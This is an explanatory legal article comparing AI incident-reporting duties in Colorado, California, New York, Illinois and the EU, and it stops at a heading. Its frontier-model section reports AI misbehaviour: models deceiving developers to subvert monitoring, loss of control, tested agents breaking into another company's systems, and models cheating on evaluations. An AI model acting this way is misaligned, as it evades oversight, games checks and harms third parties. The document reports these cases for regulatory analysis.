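# Duties to report known AI risks and incidents to regulators and other developers within fixed deadlines

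## What the duties require and which are in force

AI reporting duties legally require a company to tell an outside party, within a set time, about a danger or harm connected with an AI system it builds or uses. Colorado enacted one in May 2024 for software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The European Union included one in its AI Act a month later, and between September 2025 and July 2026 California, New York and Illinois passed laws for the most powerful models. Some of these duties are now in force, some start in January 2027, and Colorado has repealed its own.

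A company might sell software that ranks job applicants and find months later that it scores people over fifty lower than younger people with the same record. By then, two hundred employers might rely on the software. The company would have to decide whom to tell and by when.

Under these laws, the seller is a developer, meaning a company that builds or substantially modifies an AI system or model (EU law uses the word "provider"). The employers are deployers, meaning companies or public bodies that use an AI system in their own work. A customer that builds the ranking model into its own hiring product, as a payroll firm might, is a downstream developer. In Colorado and Illinois, the attorney general, who is the state's chief legal officer, enforces both the AI law and the consumer protection law.

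"Deploy" has different meanings in the Colorado and Illinois laws. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), it meant using a system, while in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* it means making a model available to a third party, which a developer does on release day. A lawyer who applies the Colorado meaning to the Illinois act will look for duties at the company using the model instead of at its developer.

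### The five parts of a duty

A reporting duty has five parts: who it binds, the trigger (the event or finding that makes a report compulsory), the deadline, the content of the report, and the recipients. Illinois, for example, puts nearly the whole duty in one paragraph. It binds every company that trains a frontier model, a very large general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The trigger is a "critical safety incident", a short list of events such as a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. The company must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. It goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

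If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead report it within 24 hours to whichever authority suits the emergency, which may be the police.

The parts of a reporting duty vary independently. California's law has the same trigger as the Illinois one but a deadline five times as long. A summary can even misstate the deadline's starting point. California's statute, in the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, gives the developer fifteen days from discovering the incident, while an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes fifteen days from the incident itself. Under the committee's version, any report of a harm discovered a month after the incident would be late.

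Who must report and who can be fined are also different questions. The reporting duty in Illinois falls on frontier developers of any size, but the penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text reaches only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes the same arrangement in California. So a small laboratory that trained a frontier model and hid a critical incident would break the law in either state and owe nothing under the penalty clause. (Few small laboratories can afford a training run of that size, which may be why nobody seems to have minded.)

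### Risks, defects and incidents

Companies report risks, defects and incidents, and a deadline that suits one may not suit another. A risk is something that may happen. For example, software that ranks job applicants may have learned mostly from records of young employees, and so may mark older people down. A defect is something wrong with the product, such as a line of code that subtracts points for a graduation date before 1995. An incident is something that has happened, such as an employer using the scores and turning away forty qualified people.

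If a legislature set a fifteen-day deadline for all of these reports, it would work tolerably well for incidents. An incident has a date, so the company can dispute only when it learned of the incident. The length of the deadline mainly determines how much investigators can find out before they have to report.

A deadline for reporting the defect is harder to set, because it has to run from someone's judgement that there is a defect. Engineers notice odd scores in March, suspect the graduation-date line in April and confirm it in June. Fifteen days from "discovery" could begin in any of those months, and a company that wants more time can get it by confirming slowly. Meanwhile the fault keeps doing damage in every copy sold, so the people who most need the report are the customers who could switch the feature off.

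It is hard to say when the fifteen days for reporting a risk would start, because developers already know of some risks when they release a system and still know of them while it is on sale. A strict reading of the deadline would require developers to report every known risk at launch, while a loose reading would never require a report, since nobody could name the day on which the knowledge began.

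Legislators have set deadlines for reporting risks either by tying them to an event or by requiring reports on a regular schedule. Colorado's 2024 statute required developers to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination (unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group through the use of AI), but the ninety-day deadline started only when there was evidence that the system had probably already discriminated. The frontier-model laws use a regular schedule. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), large developers in all three states must send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

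No AI law so far requires a report for a defect alone. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes malfunctions, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, but only those that lead to a listed kind of harm. Under that definition, a developer that finds a coding error before it causes such harm has nothing to report.

The right deadline also depends on the kind of harm. Discrimination in application decisions shows up only after someone has collected a few thousand of them and compared groups, so a ninety-day deadline is not unreasonable. If a model is helping someone attack a hospital's network, a ninety-day deadline is useless, and 24 hours makes sense even though the first report will get some facts wrong.

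### The case for compulsion, and the objection

The argument for mandatory reporting starts with developers knowing far more about their systems than outsiders do. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers monitor their own systems: automatic filters screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers recheck whatever the filters flag, and offline monitors review the accumulated logs. Outsiders see almost none of this, and developers have good reasons to keep quiet. Disclosing a problem can lose them customers, bring lawsuits and damage their reputations, while much of the benefit goes to others: deployers who can stop using the system, competitors who can check their own products for the same fault, and the public. A company that voluntarily discloses a problem also looks worse than a competitor that has the same problem and says nothing. Requiring all of them to report removes that disadvantage,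 at least among the companies that comply.

The premise is only partly true because signs of trouble are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies, downstream developers and the applications built on a model. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single company can see them all. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure concerns service failures at cloud companies and may not apply to discrimination or catastrophic misuse, but it suggests that a duty that relies on the developer's own monitoring tools will miss many incidents.

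The Illinois act provides a channel for the public to report incidents. Colorado's 2024 law gave deployers their own duty to notify the attorney general within ninety days, according to the official summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The EU's Code of Practice, which model developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, has signatories tell deployers and users where to report.

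Against all this, companies object that reports cost time, expose secrets and may discourage the testing that turns problems up in the first place.

How long a report takes depends largely on what the law requires it to contain. The three items in an Illinois report take an afternoon to write once the facts are known. Sorting through alerts to find the one that deserves a report takes far longer, but a careful company would have to do that anyway. The Code of Practice requires more work. According to METR, signatories must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution.

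Legislators have mostly agreed to protect developers' secrets. Members of the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). Illinois exempts the reports from its Freedom of Information Act, and Colorado's statute would have excused developers from disclosing trade secrets. These protections weaken the objection that reporting would expose trade secrets, but they also mean that outsiders learn little, and only after a delay. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the first official report on the incidents filed under it is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

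The serious worry is that starting the clock when a company discovers a problem discourages testing, since a company that looks less hard will find and report less. Colorado's drafters came close to writing this incentive into the statute, because one of their two triggers was discovery "through the developer's ongoing testing and analysis". They did specify that using a system solely to test it for discrimination did not count as discrimination. Illinois has a similar carve-out, under which a model that deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception has not caused a reportable incident. Both provisions protect the test itself, but not the company from what the test reveals about a system customers already have, which a cautious general counsel would prefer not to know. How many companies would actually test less is an empirical question that the argument from incentives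 cannot settle.

### The laws as they stand in December 2026

| Law | Who it binds | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 (SB 24-205) | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Evidence of algorithmic discrimination | 90 days | Attorney general; developers also had to tell known deployers and other developers | Repealed 14 May 2026; never took effect |
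| Colorado 2026 (SB 26-189) | Developers of automated decision-making technology | Material update to the system | A reasonable time | Deployers | Duties start 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit delays them |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | In force since 1 January 2026 |
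| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Starts 1 January 2027 |
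| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, by kind of harm | National market surveillance authority | Start date uncertain after a May 2026 agreement to delay the Act |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by kind of harm | European AI Office | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; AI Office can enforce since 2 August 2026 |

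The status column is the most likely to go out of date, and some of its entries are better supported than others. The Illinois date comes from the last section of the act. The Colorado date comes from the legislature's own summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), which also lists an "effective date" of 14 May 2026, the day the governor signed the act. The act became law that day, but its duties begin in January unless x.AI's pending legal challenge delays them, a possibility noted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The old Colorado law was repealed weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

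The dates for California, New York and the Code of Practice come from a comparison that METR updated in July 2026, and a company should check them against the official texts before relying on them. Older summaries of New York's act are out of date because amendments in 2026 replaced its original definition of an incident with California's.

Article 73's start date needs the most careful checking. The AI Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most of its provisions, but in May 2026 the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay implementation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists that agreement among the pressures behind Colorado's change of course. A company that sells high-risk systems in Europe can rely only on the amended text in the EU's Official Journal for its date.

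The federal government opposes state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws in court, and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override them. As of August 2026, KPMG could not tell whether the California, New York or Illinois statute would face a challenge. All three statutes let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead, if those rules are at least as strict.

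The seller of the hiring software has few of the duties in this table. Its product is much smaller than a frontier model, so the California, New York and Illinois duties do not apply. Colorado's 2024 law would have given it ninety days to report the problem to the attorney general and every customer it knew of. From January, the replacement law requires it to tell deployers about material updates, which would probably include a fix. The official summary lists no duty to tell the attorney general, or anyone else, about the applicants whom the software has already marked down. The seller could have to report the problem in Europe, because the AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and counts a breach of fundamental-rights obligations as a serious incident. It would have fifteen days to do so once Article 73 applies.

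A company dealing with a problem can work through the questions below in order, unless someone is in immediate physical danger. In that case, the 24-hour notice comes first.

1. Does any duty bind this company, for this system, in this place, on today's date?
2. Does what happened, or what the company found, meet that law's definition of a reportable event?
3. On what day, or at what hour, did the clock start?
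4. What must the report contain, who will be able to read it, and can anyone use it against the company?
5. Which deployers, downstream developers or affected outsiders need a warning as well?
6. Where the law sets no fixed number of days, how soon is soon enough?

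## Warning of discrimination within ninety days: Colorado's 2024 law and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 law was the only American law in the table to set a fixed deadline for warnings about discrimination, and a legislature that wants to set another will probably start from its wording. Most of the problems with that wording are in one long sentence, section 6-1-1702(5) of the state's code, which specified whom a developer had to warn, about what, and how soon.

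### The developer's duty, clause by clause

The duty applied to developers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected someone's access to work, education, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or essential government services, or the price of any of them. A score was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome, so software that only ranked applicants for a human recruiter was high-risk. A payroll firm that adapted the ranking model would itself have become a developer if its changes created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination.

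The developer had to warn the attorney general, in whatever form the attorney general prescribed, and "all known deployers or other developers" of the system. The word "known" made this duty easier to meet, because a developer that sold through resellers could write to the customers in its records, and the clause did not require it to trace the rest.

The seller had to give this warning "without unreasonable delay" and within ninety days at most. A seller that had confirmed the problem and drafted its letter by day ten could therefore have broken the law by waiting until day eighty-nine to send it. It is hard to tell where the number came from. The act sets a ninety-day limit six times, for tasks as different as updating a web page, redoing an impact assessment and answering the attorney general's requests for documents. The limit therefore looks more like a drafting habit than a judgement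 about how long a discrimination warning should take.

The ninety-day period began when a developer discovered, through its own "ongoing testing and analysis", that a system already in use had caused algorithmic discrimination or was "reasonably likely" to have caused it. It also began when the developer received a credible report from a deployer that the system had caused such discrimination. The deployer had to report discrimination that had happened, so an employer's message that the scores looked skewed would not have started the period, though it would have given the developer good reason to run a test.

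Nobody else could start it. Suppose a newspaper had run five thousand invented CVs through the hiring software and published the age gap. The newspaper was not a deployer, and the test was not the developer's, so the seller owed no notice until it had checked the finding for itself. The same went for a rejected applicant or a university researcher. (One could argue that reading the newspaper's data closely is "analysis". No court had the chance to decide.)

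Both events also required a legal judgement, because algorithmic discrimination had to be unlawful. A gap in scores is not always unlawful, since an employer can sometimes defend it by showing that the test measures something the job requires. A statistician might find the gap in an afternoon, but the ninety days began only when the developer concluded that the gap was illegal or probably illegal, or when a customer credibly reported that it was illegal.

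### Known risks without a deadline

The developer had to disclose "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of discrimination from the system's intended uses. The ninety days began only when the developer had evidence of harm, so it could know of a serious risk for years without facing a deadline to disclose it.

Suppose the seller's tests in January show that applicants over fifty score eight points lower than younger people with the same record, and it releases the software anyway in March. Subsection (2) required the seller to give each employer documentation that disclosed the risk, explained how it had tested for discrimination and described what it had done about the problem. Subsection (4) required a public summary of how it managed such risks. The seller also owed applicants reasonable care, and may well have breached that duty by selling a product with a known eight-point gap.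 But it did not have to notify the attorney general in January or in March, because the software had not yet been used and so could not have discriminated against anyone. The attorney general could require the seller to hand over the documentation within ninety days, but would have needed some reason to ask for it.

On 5 September the seller analyses six months of real decisions and concludes that the software has probably kept older applicants from getting jobs. The ninety-day period starts that day, so the seller must give notice by 4 December at the latest. The notice warns employers about a risk they have had in writing since March, but the attorney general learns of it for the first time. If the seller had not done the September analysis, no deadline would have started unless an employer complained.

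There is a case for requiring notice only after evidence of harm. Every system that ranks people carries some foreseeable risk of discrimination, and a duty to notify the attorney general of each risk would have produced many reports but few leads. The drawback is that the state learns of a known bias only after people have lost jobs because of it.

### What the notice had to contain

The mismatch also made it unclear what the notice had to contain. On a narrow reading, the developer had to disclose only the risk behind the triggering event, such as the age gap in the hiring software. On a broad reading, a single discovery required it to disclose every known or foreseeable risk of discrimination in the system's intended uses, such as a risk to disabled applicants that had not yet harmed anyone.

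The text favours the broad reading. It refers to "any" risks, in the plural, and the drafters asked for less elsewhere, since a deployer's notice under section 6-1-1703(7) had only to disclose "the discovery". The broad reading would also have given the attorney general new information, because developers did not have to send the state their documentation unless asked. The narrow reading still makes practical sense, because the deadline ran from one discovery about one problem, and deployers should already have had the other risks in their documentation.

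Read literally, the clause required the developer to disclose risks, but not to disclose that discrimination had occurred. A developer could have reported a foreseeable risk that its software would disadvantage older applicants without mentioning forty people the software had already disadvantaged. The attorney general could have fixed this by making rules on the contents of notices, but had not issued final rules when the legislature replaced the law. The safest notice for a developer to send would have described the discrimination it had found and included the full list of known risks.

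### The deployer's parallel duty

An employer had to notify the attorney general within ninety days of discovering that the software had caused discrimination, but not if it found only that discrimination was probable. The source of the discovery did not matter, so an employer that learned of the discrimination from a newspaper, and accepted that it was true, had to report it.

The deployer did not have to tell the developer, a serious omission because a deployer's report was one of the two events that started the developer's clock. One employer could find the age gap, write to the attorney general on day ninety and fully comply with its notice duty, while the seller and the other 199 employers heard nothing. If the employer also sent the letter to the seller, the seller would have had another ninety days to warn its other customers. The last customer might then have been warned six months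 after the first discovery without anyone exceeding the ninety-day limit.

A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time staff did not have to run a risk-management programme, complete impact assessments or review its systems each year, provided it used the software as intended, did not train it on its own data and passed on the developer's impact assessment. It still had to report discrimination, even though it was exempt from the duties to look for it.

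### Whether a notice was a confession

A developer deciding whether to send a notice would have asked its lawyers what the state, or a rejected applicant, could do with it.

Besides trade secrets, the developer could withhold information that was protected by other laws or whose disclosure would create a security risk to the developer. These exemptions covered details such as the weight the model gives to each line of a CV, but it is hard to see how the bare fact of an age gap could be a trade secret. Section 6-1-1705(3) provided a broader exemption, lifting the act's obligations where compliance would violate an evidentiary privilege. Companies often commission bias audits through their lawyers so that they can claim this privilege. It generally protects communications with a lawyer and not the underlying facts, so the claim might have failed, but a company could have spent a long time arguing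 it.

In an action by the attorney general, a developer had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if it had complied with all of section 6-1-1702, including the notice clause, and with any rules. A developer that hid a finding therefore lost the presumption and also committed a separate violation. xAI later put the penalty at up to $20,000 per violation.

The act also gave a defence to companies that found and cured their own violations. The company had to find the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review, and it had to be following a recognised risk-management framework. The burden of proof was on the company. The act did not define "cure". Deleting code that penalises old graduation dates, for example, stops the harm but does nothing for applicants already rejected. A company that quietly repaired its system would also still have been in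 violation for failing to give notice.

Under the AI act, then, a developer could give notice without admitting a violation. A developer broke the act by failing to take reasonable care, and even a careful developer can sell a system that turns out to discriminate. If a customer's report had started the ninety-day period, the developer could pass on the allegation without accepting it.

The act created no private right to sue, but it left existing rights alone, and it confined both the presumption and the cure defence to actions by the attorney general. A notice in which the seller described a risk of unlawful discrimination would have been useful to an applicant suing under ordinary discrimination law, and the seller had to send that notice to every customer it knew of. The act exempted from Colorado's open-records law any documentation that the attorney general demanded, but it had no matching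 exemption for the ninety-day notices.

Deployers faced greater legal risk. An employer that discovered the system had caused unlawful discrimination had to disclose this in a notice, which came close to a confession, and rejected applicants usually sue the employer. Barring the use of notices as evidence would have removed much of this risk, but it would also have deprived the people with the best claims of some evidence.

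### Two years of postponement

Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 17 May 2024 and criticised it the same day, raising two objections, neither about the notice clause. He worried that separate rules in each state would hamper innovation, and he objected that the law regulated the results of AI systems "regardless of intent", whereas discrimination law generally focuses on intentional conduct. American law does also cover some unintended effects.

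Within a month, the governor, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor had publicly promised to revise it. In May 2025 the governor and others asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. In August the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have received the notices, called the law "really problematic". Legislators met in a special session that month but could not agree on amendments. They only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, in a bill the governor signed on 28 August, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). By then he was also concerned about the cost to state and local government and to business.

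Companies made the cost argument more bluntly. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that many in the technology industry feared the law would lead companies to avoid doing business in Colorado. The larger burdens were the risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, but Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) also lists self-reporting among the "heaviest compliance lifts".

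### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok model, sued to stop the law. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) rests on four constitutional grounds:

- **Free speech.** Training a model involves expressive choices, so a duty to prevent discriminatory effects would force xAI to change what Grok expresses. The law also exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which xAI called favouring one viewpoint.
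- **Interstate commerce.** The law followed Colorado residents everywhere, and so would regulate development and use that took place wholly outside the state.
- **Vagueness.** Terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" were too loose to tell a company what to do.
- **Equal protection.** The law wrote a preference for some kinds of discrimination into the state's code without sufficient justification.

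A separate free-speech count argued that the disclosure duties unconstitutionally compelled speech. It relied on Supreme Court decisions that protect a speaker's right to withhold facts as well as opinions. This is the claim that matters for reporting laws in general, because taken to its limit it would also threaten requirements that American companies report product defects, data breaches and workplace injuries to the government. However, courts have often given states more room when they require businesses to disclose plain facts.

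Colorado's notice was open to attack because it was not purely factual. The developer had to describe a risk of "algorithmic discrimination" under a definition that xAI rejected as political. A duty to report selection rates by age group, without a legal label, would be easier to defend.

xAI also described the duty as wider than it was. Near the start of the complaint it told the court that a developer must notify the attorney general if discrimination is "reasonably likely" to occur. The statute's phrase was "reasonably likely to have caused", which refers to the past, as a later paragraph of the complaint correctly quotes. On xAI's earlier version, the January test of the hiring software would have required a notice before release.

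xAI had a better argument, though it did not put it this way, that the law was a poor fit for general-purpose models like Grok. A vendor of hiring software knows what its product is for and can ask its customers for their results. xAI said that customers could use Grok to screen CVs or help with mortgage applications. Its consumer terms banned high-stakes automated decisions, but its business terms did not expressly do so. It is far from clear which of these were "intended uses", or how xAI could have tested what each customer did with Grok's answers.

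The federal Justice Department moved to join the lawsuit on xAI's side on 24 April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The legislature replaced the law before any court ruled on the constitutional claims. The closest indication of how a court might rule came from xAI's challenge to a California law on disclosing training data. A federal court refused to block that law in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026), and xAI appealed.

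### The order not to enforce

On 27 April the Colorado court granted a joint request from xAI and the attorney general to suspend enforcement. The order, as Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, bars the attorney general from even opening an investigation into violations that occur up to fourteen days after a ruling on xAI's forthcoming motion for a preliminary injunction. It applies to violations of the 2024 law and of any replacement enacted in that session. This protection is more generous than an ordinary pause because it depends on when the violation happened, so a breach during that period would stay protected after the period ended.

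Accounts of the order disagree on whom it protects and when xAI's motion is due. Jenner & Block describe a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the passage that Davis Wright Tremaine quote does not limit the promise to xAI. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated a deadline of 11 June 2026 for the motion, 28 days after the replacement law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) gives 28 days from either final rules or a replacement law, and Jenner & Block expected the motion after rulemaking. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, still described enforcement as suspended in October. If no ruling comes before January, the new law's duties can begin on time, but the attorney general will be unable to penalise anyone for ignoring them.

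### The replacement

Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and it followed the recommendations of a working group that the governor had convened the previous autumn, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). The governor signed it thirteen days later, on 14 May, after two years of failed amendments.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the 2024 law's provisions in its first section, but its fifth section delays almost the entire act, apparently including that repeal, until 1 January 2027. Read literally, this means the ninety-day duty came into force on 30 June 2026 and lasts until the end of December. The legislature probably did not intend this result, and Morrison Foerster and other law firms concluded that the 2024 law would never take effect. The question makes little practical difference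 while the court's order stands, because only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law. A company that found discrimination in its product during those months should still ask a lawyer before concluding that it had no duty to notify anyone.

The new law replaces "high-risk" systems with "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. Its notice duty is a different kind of duty:

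| | Developer, 2024 law | Deployer, 2024 law | Developer, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Own testing shows actual or probable discrimination, or a deployer credibly reports it | Discovery that the system has caused discrimination | Material update, substantial modification, or change to intended use, limitations or risk mitigation |
| Subject of the notice | Known or reasonably foreseeable risks | The discovery | The update or change |
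| Recipients | Attorney general, known deployers and other developers | Attorney general | Each deployer |
| Time allowed | No unreasonable delay; 90 days at most | No unreasonable delay; 90 days at most | A reasonable time |

The seller may still have to warn its customers of a newly discovered age gap, but without a fixed deadline. The discovery is not an update, since the software has not changed. But the seller must make "known limitations", including known risks, available to deployers, so it has to revise that documentation once it knows of the gap. The revision is arguably a change to the system's limitations, and the seller must notify each deployer of such changes within a reasonable time. A seller that preferred not to warn its customers could reply that the limitation had always existed and only its knowledge had changed.

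A repair is a clearer case because it alters the scores and so counts as a material update. The seller may announce the repair in public release notes if it also alerts each deployer to the release. An employer that skims the notes may never realise why the scores changed.

The new documentation duty covers known risks but no longer covers reasonably foreseeable ones. The list of recipients also no longer includes other developers, although Byte Back (2026) reports that draft rules of August 2026 would extend obligations to "midstream" developers.

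Until 2030, a developer that fails to warn will usually have a chance to cure the violation before the attorney general takes any action. It has sixty days from an official notice to do so, provided the attorney general thinks the violation can be cured and the developer did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly. But the attorney general must first learn of the violation, and developers no longer have to report anything. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a position for the Department of Law to administer the new act.

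*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy and civil-rights group EPIC, lists reporting to the attorney general among the "important safety and testing requirements" that the legislature removed. Supporters of the new law can answer that it gives people more direct help. A deployer must tell a rejected applicant within thirty days what part the software played, and the applicant can ask for corrections to wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

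Those rights help with individual mistakes, but they are a poor substitute for the notice when the fault is systematic. A 57-year-old who receives an explanation of one rejection cannot tell from it that the software marks down everyone over fifty. The developer can detect this if it collects results from its customers, and an attorney general who received a notice would also know. EPIC's argument is stronger, though nobody ever enforced the 2024 duty and it is impossible to know how many developers would have complied.

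Business groups still find the replacement demanding. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to allow at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this policy does not bind future enforcement. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules in the same October consultation.

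### Similar bills in other states

Virginia and Connecticut considered similar laws. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, which covered developers and deployers of high-risk systems, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Connecticut's Senate passed versions of SB 2 in 2024 and 2025, and both died without a vote in the House.

Connecticut has since enacted an AI law, the CART Act, whose first obligations began on 1 October 2026. According to Mills, one of them requires employers to state in their official layoff notices whether AI played a part. That requirement concerns job losses and doesn't help an employer whose hiring software is biased. It is uncertain whether any state has a ninety-day discrimination notice in force in December 2026. A company that sells hiring or lending software across the country should check each state's current law, including Connecticut's, before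 assuming that Colorado's repeal removed any such duty.

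## Deciding whether an event is reportable in California, New York and Illinois

The frontier-model laws deal with dangers such as a model helping someone build a weapon, which are larger than those posed by a biased hiring tool. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The three laws define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the legal research group LawAI. The definition covers four kinds of event, three of which count only if harm has already occurred. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without physically hurting anyone, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

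### Which developers must report

A company counts as a frontier developer once it begins to train a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold. In the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after release, so a developer close to 10²⁶ needs to keep a running count of operations.

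The wording is less clear about companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a firm downloads a model that took 2×10²⁶ operations to train, and fine-tunes it for hospitals using a thousandth as much computing power. The definition of a frontier model adds the two amounts together, so the firm's version seems to qualify. But to count as a frontier developer, a firm has to do its training "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which suggests that only the original developer must report. Legislators probably intended the narrower reading, since the broader one would cover every small firm that adjusts a large open model.

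The duty to report does not depend on revenue, but only developers above the $500 million revenue threshold can be fined. The threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of a developer's affiliates, so a ten-person laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could count as a large developer.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (October 2026), Matias and Zhang argued that reporting should extend to open models and AI agents outside the frontier laws. In their most worrying example, University of Toronto researchers showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Models small enough to run that way usually take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so their developers would owe no report. California's legislators acknowledged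 in their findings, included in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. For now, California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents that involve smaller models.

These laws don't require the victim of an incident to report it, but the victim may choose to. California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts confidential reports from both developers and the public through the portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. According to the statute on Counsel Stack, the office must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review those from the public.

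### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Two of the four kinds depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
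- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to those of California and New York. The Illinois definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from the federal government's lawful activities. In Illinois, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

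#### Access to model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If someone accesses, changes or copies the weights without authorisation, the developer must report it only if death or bodily injury results. Suppose a contractor copies the weights of an unreleased model in March and sells them to a criminal gang. The developer finds out the next day but does not have to report the theft. In October the gang uses the model to attack a hospital's network, and a patient is injured. The developer must now report the theft if it can connect the attack with its own model. Had it reported the theft when it found out, the state would have had seven months to warn hospitals.

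#### Harm from a catastrophic risk

A developer must also report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena take this to require harm on the scale in the definition, so that the 51st casualty makes the event reportable. The clause could also be read to cover smaller harms from a risk of that size, because it does not expressly require the harm itself to be that large. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who releases a chemical weapon in a crowded station and, by luck, kills only three people. One could argue that a catastrophic risk materialized and did some harm. On Arnold and Llerena's reading, the developer would not have to report those three deaths under this clause. The other clauses would not require a report either, unless the weapon-maker had used stolen weights or the developer had lost control of the model. No court has ruled on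 which reading is right, so a developer in that position should report.

#### Loss of control

Loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. The Illinois act does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a model that ignores a stop command for ten minutes qualifies. If an uncontrolled model causes someone to break a wrist, the developer must report it. If the model destroys $900 million of property but injures nobody, the loss-of-control clause does not apply, and the damage is too small to count as a catastrophe.

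#### Deception of the developer

Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. It occurs when a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The clause does not require the developer to have released the model.

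The risk condition keeps the number of reports manageable. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. One model was told to update a web app but instead took a screenshot of a fake version. If all such cheating were reportable, developers would file reports every day, and an important one could easily go unread.

### Deadlines and recipients

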